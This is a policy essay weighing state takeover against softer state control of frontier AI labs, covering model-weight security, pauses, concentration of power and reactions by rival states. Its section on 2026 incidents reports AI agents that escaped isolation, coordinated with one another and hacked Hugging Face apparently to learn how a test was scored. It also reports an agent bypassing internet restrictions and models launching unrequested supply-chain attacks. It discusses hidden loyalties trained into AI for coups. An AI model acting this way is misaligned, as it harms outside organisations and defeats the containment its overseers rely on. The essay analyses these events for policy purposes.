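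Governments also tend to start slowly. Situational Awareness recounts that after Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee in charge ignored its report for months. Washington began a full-scale effort only in December 1941, and tested a bomb about three and a half years later. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, thought official slowness had delayed the bomb by at least a year. A similar delay could matter more in AI, where labs release new models every few months. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, which suggests that the problem persists, although one company's experience may not be typical.

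A single project would also lose the pressure of competition and the chance that one lab succeeds with a method the others have dismissed. The Manhattan Project funded several methods at once, including three ways of enriching uranium, and an AGI project could fund rival teams too. But each team would then get only part of the compute, which would reduce the benefit of pooling it, and officials would have to keep funding a method that seemed to be falling behind. Nobody has measured how much of the labs' speed comes from competition. The harm from resignations is just as uncertain, because researchers' threats to leave are hard to judge until a government announces a takeover.

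### A weapon or a general input?

Opponents of nationalisation can also question the comparison with the bomb. Armed forces depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet governments mostly buy these from private producers. They keep only the last few steps of military production secret, such as the design of a bomber's engines. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees so much of their production. If AI is more like electricity, a model becomes a weapon only when someone combines it with secret data, special software and military equipment. The state could guard these and let companies compete to supply the model. Restricting the model too would slow down thousands of civilian users and add little security.

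This argument is weak in that the later steps may be easy. A few engineers can build useful software around an existing model in months, while training the model takes a huge cluster. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights could add its own data and tools. The model would then be the hard part to reproduce, as enriched uranium was for the bomb. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos supports this view, because the company thought the model was dangerous before any army had adapted it.

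Mythos is a good reason to control who gets certain models, but it does not show that a state would build the next one faster. If most of AI's value comes from the many uses people find for it, the country will move faster by restricting a few dangerous abilities than by taking over the whole industry.

### Can a company stop a state from stealing its model?

In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal an AGI's weights after a private crash programme, if the theft were its top priority. The expert thought that cutting the chance to below 10% would more or less require a government project. Aschenbrenner doesn't name the expert or explain the basis for the estimate. His own argument is easier to assess. He thinks only a state can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, protect data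 centres like military bases and draw on what agencies such as the NSA know about foreign attackers.

The research organisation RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI for its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report lists 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights, including bribery, wiretaps and military takeover. Some attacks are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable to gain full remote control of a device. The report also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

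| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor sign-in and standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, with outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, and two independent layers of defence |
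| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some believed SL3 would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in the field.

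Labs do not publish their security levels. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on a standard for SL5, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris call it almost certain that China has penetrated every American frontier lab. People inside the labs told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

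Many of RAND's interviewees pointed out that the public rarely learns of the most advanced state attacks, so the insiders could still be right. Experts widely believe that the labs are weak against top-level attackers, but the regular theft of their weights remains an allegation.

### States have lost secrets too

Klaus Fuchs had signed Britain's Official Secrets Act and was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when he joined the Manhattan Project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Klaus Fuchs*, he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, worked on the implosion bomb and watched its first test. Decrypted cables exposed him only in 1949, about seven years after he began spying. Some experts estimate that his information brought the first Soviet test forward by one to two years.

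Theodore Hall, another scientist at Los Alamos, also spied and supplied material that helped confirm what Fuchs had passed on. The FBI learned of this in the early 1950s, but Hall admitted nothing. The government dropped the matter because it did not want to reveal in court that it had decoded Soviet messages, according to a history published by OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical archive. The threat of prison that Aschenbrenner cites deters spies less if the government is unwilling to put them on trial.

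The army opened more than 1,500 leak investigations during the Manhattan Project, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Counterintelligence agents posed as electricians, gamblers and exterminators, and one worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. FAS notes that Soviet agents still penetrated the project. More recent security failures include breaches at several American intelligence agencies and the theft of 22 million security-clearance files, which the government relies on for vetting.

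Fuchs's case is more relevant to the theft of research secrets than of weights, because a researcher can memorise a new training method but not terabytes of data. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes explains that the Soviets learned from espionage which approaches to skip, so their bomb took a fraction of the time and money. They still had to build it, whereas a state that stole AI weights would have the finished product. A state that stole the methods would save much of the cost of developing its own model.

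A government project would also inherit the security weaknesses of the existing supply chain. The Harrises warn that data centres depend on Chinese-made components, which could hide tools for spying or sabotage, and that moving production to America would take years.

This history weakens the claim that state control is enough to prevent theft, and it makes the expert's figure of less than 10% look optimistic. It doesn't show that private labs are as secure as states. As far as the public record shows, private labs have not yet faced the kind of sustained effort that the Soviet Union made.

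### How much security can a contract require?

RAND expected labs to need help from security agencies, which is a much weaker requirement than state ownership. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to find out how secure private labs can become. They work with a non-profit task force, and security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

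A contract or regulation could impose most of the security requirements on a lab. The lab's network would have no outside connections, its buildings would meet rules for handling secret intelligence, and only approved code could run near the model weights. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, so a state project that bought the same chips would have the same gaps.

Personnel checks are harder for a private company than for a government. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest practical private substitute for government clearances, but they are not sure that it is enough. Labs may need classified contracts, information from security agencies or new legal powers, all of which are compatible with private ownership. Defence contractors already employ people with clearances, who can go to prison for leaking secrets.

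Belfield suggests introducing such duties in stages. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their weights. The rules would become stricter as models grew more dangerous, and intelligence agencies would help with the highest levels of security. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) argues that labs should be treated as strategic national assets instead of commercial technology companies. Belfield's stages could achieve much of this without changing who owns the labs.

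Commercial sales are harder to reconcile with this level of security, because a lab that sells access to a model has to run copies of it on machines that serve customers over the internet. RAND found that supporting such products at SL5 would need further research. A state project could avoid the problem by selling nothing. A private lab could also keep its best model offline, and Thiergart and colleagues expect this to become more attractive once AI can automate research, because using the model internally would then be worth more than selling access. Until then, the lab would give up revenue it needs.

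Strict security also slows research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that protection against states would greatly slow both safety and capabilities work. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a 10% slowdown, which would lose a lab 1.2 months of progress a year, enough for a rival that started a month behind and skipped the precautions to overtake it. He still thinks the country would benefit, since research at 90% speed is better than research that rivals steal. A rule that bound every lab would spread the slowdown evenly, and the state could enforce it without owning any of them.

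The strictest measures might also cancel part of the speed gained by pooling compute. The draft standard keeps each protected set of weights in one facility and physically limits how fast data can leave. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second:

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 23 days

A thief would need more than three weeks to copy the model, which gives guards time to notice. But data centres that train a model together may have to exchange updates as large as the weights, and each exchange would face the same delay. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules. They mention carrying updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives as one option. A secure national project might therefore have to move its chips and power supply to one place before it could use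 them together.

### Spending a lead on caution

On safety, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States may want to "spend some of our lead" on making AI safe, which competing labs could do only if they coordinated. Suppose the best American lab is one month ahead of its nearest domestic rival and 12 months ahead of China. If it stops for three months to investigate a worrying test result, it falls two months behind the domestic rival. A single American project could stop for three months and still be nine months ahead of China.

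Anthropic's conduct fits this argument. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped the pledge for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

This arithmetic works only if the United States is well ahead of its foreign rivals. If China is two months behind, or has stolen the weights, a national project faces the same pressure as a private lab. The country would also keep the same nine-month lead under soft nationalisation, without a single owner, if the government could order every American lab to stop for three months and check that they had.

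A government that starts a project to win a race may also be unwilling to give up any of its lead. The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested a bomb two months later. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AGI as a national security matter makes a dangerous race more likely. In September 2026, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. A project under his direction might therefore have been less willing to pause than the labs were that summer, though this is an inference from his public remarks.

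Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who designed the training checkpoints in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that an incautious project could damage national security more than leaving AI in private hands. She wants its leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race if they find they cannot build AGI safely. Even Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government project would be competent. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI just as high under a national project as under light regulation of private labs. Their ratings are judgements, but they imply that centralisation alone wouldn't solve the problem.

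### What private developers did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

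The incident shows that a leading private lab failed to contain its own system. A properly isolated network like the one in the SL5 draft might have prevented it, and Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against spies largely overlap with defences against AI that tries to escape. But OpenAI had also believed that its agents were isolated. A state laboratory could make the same mistake, and a contract could require a private lab to isolate its systems properly.

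OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

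On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

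These decisions show that a private lab can stop for safety. They are weaker evidence that labs can use a lead to slow down before anything goes wrong, because the training pauses followed incidents and the first lasted only two weeks. Competitors also kept going. Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days after OpenAI disclosed its wider pause.

Some of the companies have themselves asked for coordination. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, as ETV Bharat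 reported. One would expect calls like Amodei's if slowing down alone puts a lab at a disadvantage, but they could also serve a company that is already ahead.

Another advantage of private development is that outsiders can publicly report safety problems. The company attacked in July was independent and could announce the attack, and METR could publish its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute later tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A classified project could hire auditors but stop them from publishing such results.

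A state might be better at passing warnings to its leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a system would have helped little in July, because OpenAI first had to discover that its agents were responsible.

### Verdicts and assumptions

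Each verdict below holds only if its assumption does.

| Aim | Hard nationalisation | Soft nationalisation | What there is to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster at one very large training run, assuming the state can gather the machines in one place and keep the staff | Faster at finding new methods and uses, assuming competition matters more than pooled compute | Private spending and chip numbers, but no state project's results |
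| Security | Stronger for a project that sells nothing, assuming the state vets its staff better than it did in the 1940s | Nearly as strong for models kept offline, assuming security agencies help and every lab bears the same costs | No confirmed public theft of weights by December 2025; the amount of secret theft is unknown |
| Safety | Better able to pause, assuming the country has a real lead and its leaders will give some of it up | Equally able to pause, assuming one enforceable rule covers every lab and outsiders can still investigate | The scale of the July attack and the length of some private pauses, but not how a state would have responded |

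## Effects on the concentration of power and on rival states

Even a fast, secure and cautious national project could be dangerous, because somebody would control the AGI it built. Supporters of a state project mostly fear that a company's chief executive would have that control, while critics fear that a president and a few officials would, and foreign governments have reason to fear either outcome.

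### Who should command it?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that democracies decided long ago that governments should control the military. He thinks that if private labs built it, a single chief executive might be able to overthrow the US government. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal.

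His case for the government is that the constitution, the courts and generals' commitment to refusing illegal orders have restrained it for more than two centuries, although its armed forces have long had the strength to seize power. He argues that nobody tries to keep the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies their own arsenals. He adds that the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested, presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023.

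But that record comes from a time when rulers needed thousands of people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days. Aschenbrenner raises this problem only for private labs, remarking in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the lab's employees, because AI would have automated most of their jobs. A president could likewise act without the cooperation of soldiers and officials if AI systems had replaced them.

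Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe three ways in which a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The people who build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and still carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.
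- A few insiders could keep the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to themselves, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

A state project under direct presidential control would let the same small group replace an army with machines and train hidden loyalties into the models. The first is mainly an option for people who command an army, and the second for people who train models. The argument is a forecast about machines that no army had in 2026, but it identifies an assumption that Aschenbrenner's trust in the chain of command depends on.

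Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a national project could threaten the liberal democracy its advocates want a US victory to protect. (Katzke also co-wrote the essay on soft nationalisation.) A system that could defeat another great power would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any institution could reliably restrain such power, and think the best outcome might be an enlightened despotism. The danger would be smaller if AI improved military strength only gradually, but there would also be less need for a crash programme.

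### One project or several?

Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they call a rough research note, compares one project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race among Western projects, but the benefit might be small, because regulation could also restrain that race and teams inside a single project could still compete. Competition also has benefits, since it gives labs reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and sell products that customers trust.

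The effect on the race with China is less clear. Bureaucracy might cancel out the speed gained by pooling compute, and China might merge its own labs or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Pausing would also be politically hard, as it would be for any project launched to win a race.

Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but that it would also attract more serious attacks. They expect a merger to protect model weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the resources to respond by trying harder.

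Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. With no Western competitor, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would become closer to the White House than any one of several labs would, because the president's attention is limited.

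For these reasons, their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but they are very unsure. They might be wrong if a government could secure one project but not several, if regulation failed to slow the Western race, or if China lacked the chips to speed up. They also put the risk of catastrophe from uncontrollable AI below 10%. A reader who puts it much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power if a merger slowed the race.

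Forethought's analysis argues that a merger is not inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned $500 billion in total and cost each developer $200 billion to train, two developers that split the revenue would each receive $250 billion and could both make a profit. A government could also limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

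The number of projects and their ownership are separate questions, however. In 1952 the US government opened a second nuclear-weapons laboratory at Livermore to compete with Los Alamos, and it owned both. Private labs could also merge into one joint venture and keep their shareholders, as Aschenbrenner expects. Hadshar and Davidson's argument therefore applies to a merger under either form of nationalisation. It applies less strongly to a state that owned several competing labs, although all would still answer to the same president.

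### Influence without a law behind it

Keeping several private labs under heavy state influence avoids a monopoly, but the state can exert that influence without a statute authorising it. After the attacks of September 2001, telephone companies helped the National Security Agency intercept Americans' international communications without court orders. The public learned of the programme only in December 2005, when *The New York Times* reported it. Customers sued, and in 2008 Congress granted the companies immunity. Private ownership did not protect these customers, though it allowed one company, Qwest, to refuse a related request for call records, reportedly because it doubted that the request was legal.

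AI labs could come under similar pressure. The Cairo Review's contributor expects soft nationalisation to advance more through improvised responses to crises, such as the restriction on Fable 5, than through legislation. Such responses make responsibility hard to trace. If a lab withdraws a model after an official calls, the lab can say it was pressured and the official can say the lab made its own decision.

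Courts can review some informal government pressure. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that could not ban books but sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, after which police officers followed up. In 2024 the Court rejected a challenge to federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not link that pressure closely enough to the decisions that had harmed them. Customers who lost access to an AI model would face the same difficulty. The lab would have better evidence, but it might not want to sue officials whose help it needed.

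Hard nationalisation is better in this respect. If the government openly owns a lab, voters and Congress at least know whom to hold responsible.

### Which checks survive?

Knowing who is responsible helps only if others can find out what that person has done. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and Congress approved the money with almost no idea of its purpose. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, asked about the plutonium plant in Washington state. He dropped the matter when the secretary of war asked him to. Officials briefed a few congressional leaders the following year.

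Secret programmes are also hard to challenge in court, because plaintiffs may be unable to prove that they are affected. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted, or certainly would intercept, their communications. A private lab that receives a formal order can show that it is affected, which is why Anthropic could sue the Pentagon over its exclusion. A state-owned lab could not easily bring such a case against the government.

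Employees of private labs can also protest in public. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. Federal employees cannot legally strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who went on strike in 1981. A contractor's staff at a state-owned site would have more freedom to strike, but anyone who revealed classified work could go to prison.

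| Check | Soft nationalisation | Hard nationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Can regulate labs and question executives, but may not hear of informal pressure | Controls the budget and can confirm leaders, but secrecy may keep most members uninformed |
| Courts | A lab can challenge a formal order, while informal pressure is hard to prove | The lab cannot easily sue its owner, and outsiders may be unable to prove harm |
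| Company board | Can refuse, at the risk of losing government support | Loses control of the work, unless Congress creates an independent board |
| Employees | Can protest, resign or join another lab | Can resign, but may have nowhere to continue the work and cannot reveal secrets |
| Press | Can speak to staff, customers and outside testers | Depends mainly on leaks and official releases |
| Rival labs | Can expose wrongdoing and offer an alternative | Disappear if the state runs the only project |

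Soft nationalisation leaves more bodies independent of the state than hard nationalisation does, but they restrain the state only if they are willing to risk angering it. Several proposals would therefore build checks into the AI itself or into how people access it. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends auditing models for hidden loyalties, giving several parties access to the most capable systems, and buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers.

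Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting a single project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Rules could also bar it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media.

Katzke and Futerman compare the AI to a soldier, who should refuse an illegal order. They want constitutional or moral principles to override its operators' instructions. This would restore some of the restraint that disappears when machines replace people. However, the government would have to accept a system that sometimes disobeyed it, and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after a dispute over two much narrower limits.

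Belfield expects a project run with allies to be less prone to misuse than a national one, because several governments would take part in decisions. Under his proposal, though, the US government would have the final say, so the allies could object and publicise a problem but could not veto a misuse.

All these safeguards depend on the project continuing to obey them once it has become powerful, and in its analysis Forethought asks what would stop a single project from ignoring its rules at that point. Unlike a lab with competitors, a monopoly would not lose customers by withholding its products, so its promise to share them would last only as long as officials chose to keep it.

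### Would rivals race or attack?

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that advocates of a race usually make: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Under these assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would expect to lose its ability to deter an attack, so it would have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished.

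Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, if it could hide its progress, or if China believed it could still win. If rivals did not understand this, there would be no reason to race. Hiding progress is unlikely to work, because huge data centres and their power supply are easy to see. For China to believe it could still win, the race would have to be so close that neither side could slow down for safety without falling behind. Security does not solve the problem either, because China can keep pace if its spies can steal the work and has more reason to attack if they cannot.

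The two authors still think that cooperation is possible, because they see the situation as a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. They use invented payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose *p* is the probability that the other side holds back:

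Holding back: 10*p*

Racing: 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

With these payoffs, holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so inspections would not have to be very reliable. The threshold depends on how bad it is to hold back while the rival races. If that outcome were worth −50 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to about 86%. If a race between both sides were also nearly as bad, at −40, it would fall to about 56%. The argument shows that rational rivals will not inevitably race, but it does not show that weak verification would be enough to prevent a race.

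In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect sabotage before any such agreement. They imagine a US Manhattan Project using the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a desert compound. Satellites could easily find the compound, and many of its top researchers would be Chinese nationals. They do not think China would wait to see whether the United States gained complete dominance or lost control of its AI.

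Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They hope the prospect of sabotage would persuade states not to seek a monopoly. A state would first spy on a rival's project, then secretly damage its training data or weights. It could move on to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and finally to missile strikes. Putting data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise total costs to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not stop hackers or disloyal staff.

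*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that this deterrence becomes unstable if projects learn to resist hacking and other sabotage, because only the threat of missiles would be left. State-level security would add to this problem, because the isolated networks that protect weights from theft would also block some of a rival's less violent options.

History supports the prediction of covert sabotage more than that of missile strikes. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iranian centrifuges, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Great powers have been more careful with each other. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A race could still lead to war indirectly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely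 to escalate into war.

### How China steers its labs

The warnings about provocation assume that Beijing would learn something new from a national project. The Cairo Review's contributor believes that Beijing already considers the US government and the labs closely linked. A former director of the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board, for example, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the agency to help with cyber operations against China. If Beijing already assumes that the state directs the labs, a formal announcement might change little.

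The contributor calls China's pattern "state steering". The government encourages state-owned companies to build computing capacity and supply it to the industry. Its latest five-year plan covers model evaluation, national monitoring of compute and public purchasing of computing services. Meanwhile, a 2025 law reaffirms the place of private companies in the economy. By the decision-rights test, the labs keep their owners and staff but would find it very hard to refuse the state. This is softer than a takeover, but China supervises its labs more closely than the United States does.

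Beijing has a practical reason to stop there. China's best labs depend on talented engineers, commercial customers and enough freedom to experiment, and a takeover could drive away the people who make a lab valuable. The contributor thinks Beijing might go further if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, if a crisis broke out over Taiwan, or if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, he expects tighter licences, more party officials inside companies and direct instructions before any formal seizure.

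Each government can easily mistake the other's soft measures for a military programme. According to the contributor, Chinese analysts take Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof that the US government will not let a company's values limit national security. American analysts often say that Chinese labs are nationalised in all but name, yet the contributor sees no evidence that those labs are deeply involved in China's military industry. This is one writer's reading of Chinese and American opinion, and neither government publishes the intelligence assessments that could confirm it.

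If Washington can restrict an American model without explanation, foreign customers have a reason to prefer Chinese open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers.

### Would a rival care who owns the lab?

In the arguments for sabotage, a rival fears a project's capabilities and its backers' aims, neither of which depends directly on who owns the project. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase "AI Manhattan Projects" for private companies' efforts to build superintelligence. A private lab that promised the Pentagon permanent military dominance would alarm Beijing more than a state laboratory that designed fusion reactors.

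The Genesis Mission, the science programme that Trump compared with the Manhattan Project, is only weak evidence of how China would react to a project that really sought a monopoly on superintelligence. The comparison did not prevent talks, since the US and China agreed ten months after the programme's launch to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

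Ownership could still matter in less direct ways. A state that puts its frontier training at one dedicated site gives a rival a clear target, and an attack there would disrupt fewer civilian services than an attack on a commercial data centre. A dedicated site could also make an arms control agreement easier to verify. Katzke and Futerman cite research which finds that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Inspectors at a dedicated site would see few company secrets, whereas at a commercial lab they would have to work among customers' data and unreleased products.

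A government can also make firmer promises about a project it commands. If Washington wanted to assure Beijing that no American lab would train a model above an agreed size, it could order a state laboratory to comply. With private labs, it would first need a law binding them all, and Beijing would have to believe the courts would uphold it.

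## How control escalates, and how it can be limited or reversed

Washington did not command any frontier AI project in early December 2026. The contributor to The Cairo Review expects any such command to grow in stages, because a sudden takeover of a lab would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution that nobody could settle quickly. He describes four stages:

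1. Visibility: labs report large training runs, computing clusters and incidents, meet security requirements and let officials evaluate their models.
2. Conditional permission: the government gets access to training runs, holds back some releases, limits risky models to trusted users and restricts the release of weights.
3. Operational integration: labs develop classified models in secure facilities, the government directs part of their capacity, and in return they get priority for chips and power.
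4. Seizure: this becomes a serious option only if the earlier stages fail to give the government what it expects, or if a crisis breaks out.

Events have not followed this order. The Pentagon was running Claude on classified networks, a third-stage measure, 15 months before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. Compulsory reporting, a first-stage measure, ended in January 2025. The stages are therefore a better guide to how much control a government has than to what it will do next.

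The contributor also thought that the improvised decisions over Fable 5 were unlikely to last through further incidents, and that officials would soon want formal powers. More incidents followed, but officials did not get those powers. When Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, the Axios story in Ya Libnan reported that there had been no new law or real enforcement in the eleven weeks since his first.

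### What could push Washington further

The contributor names four triggers that could move the United States to the third stage or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example by finding unknown software flaws or making biological engineering much easier. The effect is stronger if the lab itself says that general release is unsafe.
- Officials learn too late about a training run, a jump in ability or a deployment.
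- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access, with the right to override the lab.
- China makes a breakthrough, a large loophole in controls on compute appears abroad, or a rival combines frontier models with its military in a way that threatens America's advantage.

Mythos was an early model to cross such a threshold, and others have followed. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

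When a lab keeps a model for its own research, officials are more likely to learn of a development too late. The June 2026 order offers the government access to models before release, so a lab that isn't planning a release has no reason to use the order's procedure.

The US military has so far been less dependent on any single AI lab than it appears. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude on its classified networks, which suggests that it depends on having a frontier model rather than on who supplies it. This is a reason for the government to keep several suppliers rather than seize one.

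These triggers all depend on AI becoming too powerful or too important to leave to private companies. Schneier and Sanders describe a different trigger, a lab's financial weakness. According to InternetUA's summary of their argument, *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), frontier models cost enormous sums and go out of date within months, while Chinese open models may be only a few months behind and push prices down. If investors gave up on OpenAI and Anthropic, the state could take over two organisations that were still valuable to the public. This route would skip the middle stages, because a failing company has little power to refuse. It looked less likely after Anthropic's $81 billion listing in November than it had in August.

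### Three events and three responses

Cheng and Katzke's essay on soft nationalisation includes three scenarios, each with its own package of measures. They offer them as illustrations, not predictions.

| Level of control | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | In early 2027, China and Saudi Arabia offer top researchers tens of millions of dollars a year, paid in advance, and hundreds leave American labs | Limits on key researchers' travel and foreign employment; government liaisons in the labs to identify them; joint research projects that pay them upfront |
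| Medium | In late 2029, American intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones that could embolden it to attack Taiwan, and the news leaks | A partnership in which labs must devote substantial resources to military AI; clearances for key staff; controls on sharing research abroad; government directors on lab boards; permits for advanced chips |
| High | In 2035, a biotech start-up's AI method makes it easy to design viruses that target ethnic groups or even individuals | Purchase of the whole start-up; transfer of its staff to a national agency; a ban on private research into the method; licences for similar work |

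"Low" describes the effect on companies. A researcher barred from taking a job abroad would probably not consider the control low, even though the lab's answers to the seven questions would stay the same. The medium package removes the lab's right to refuse military work and gives officials a say over its compute, so it is clearly soft nationalisation.

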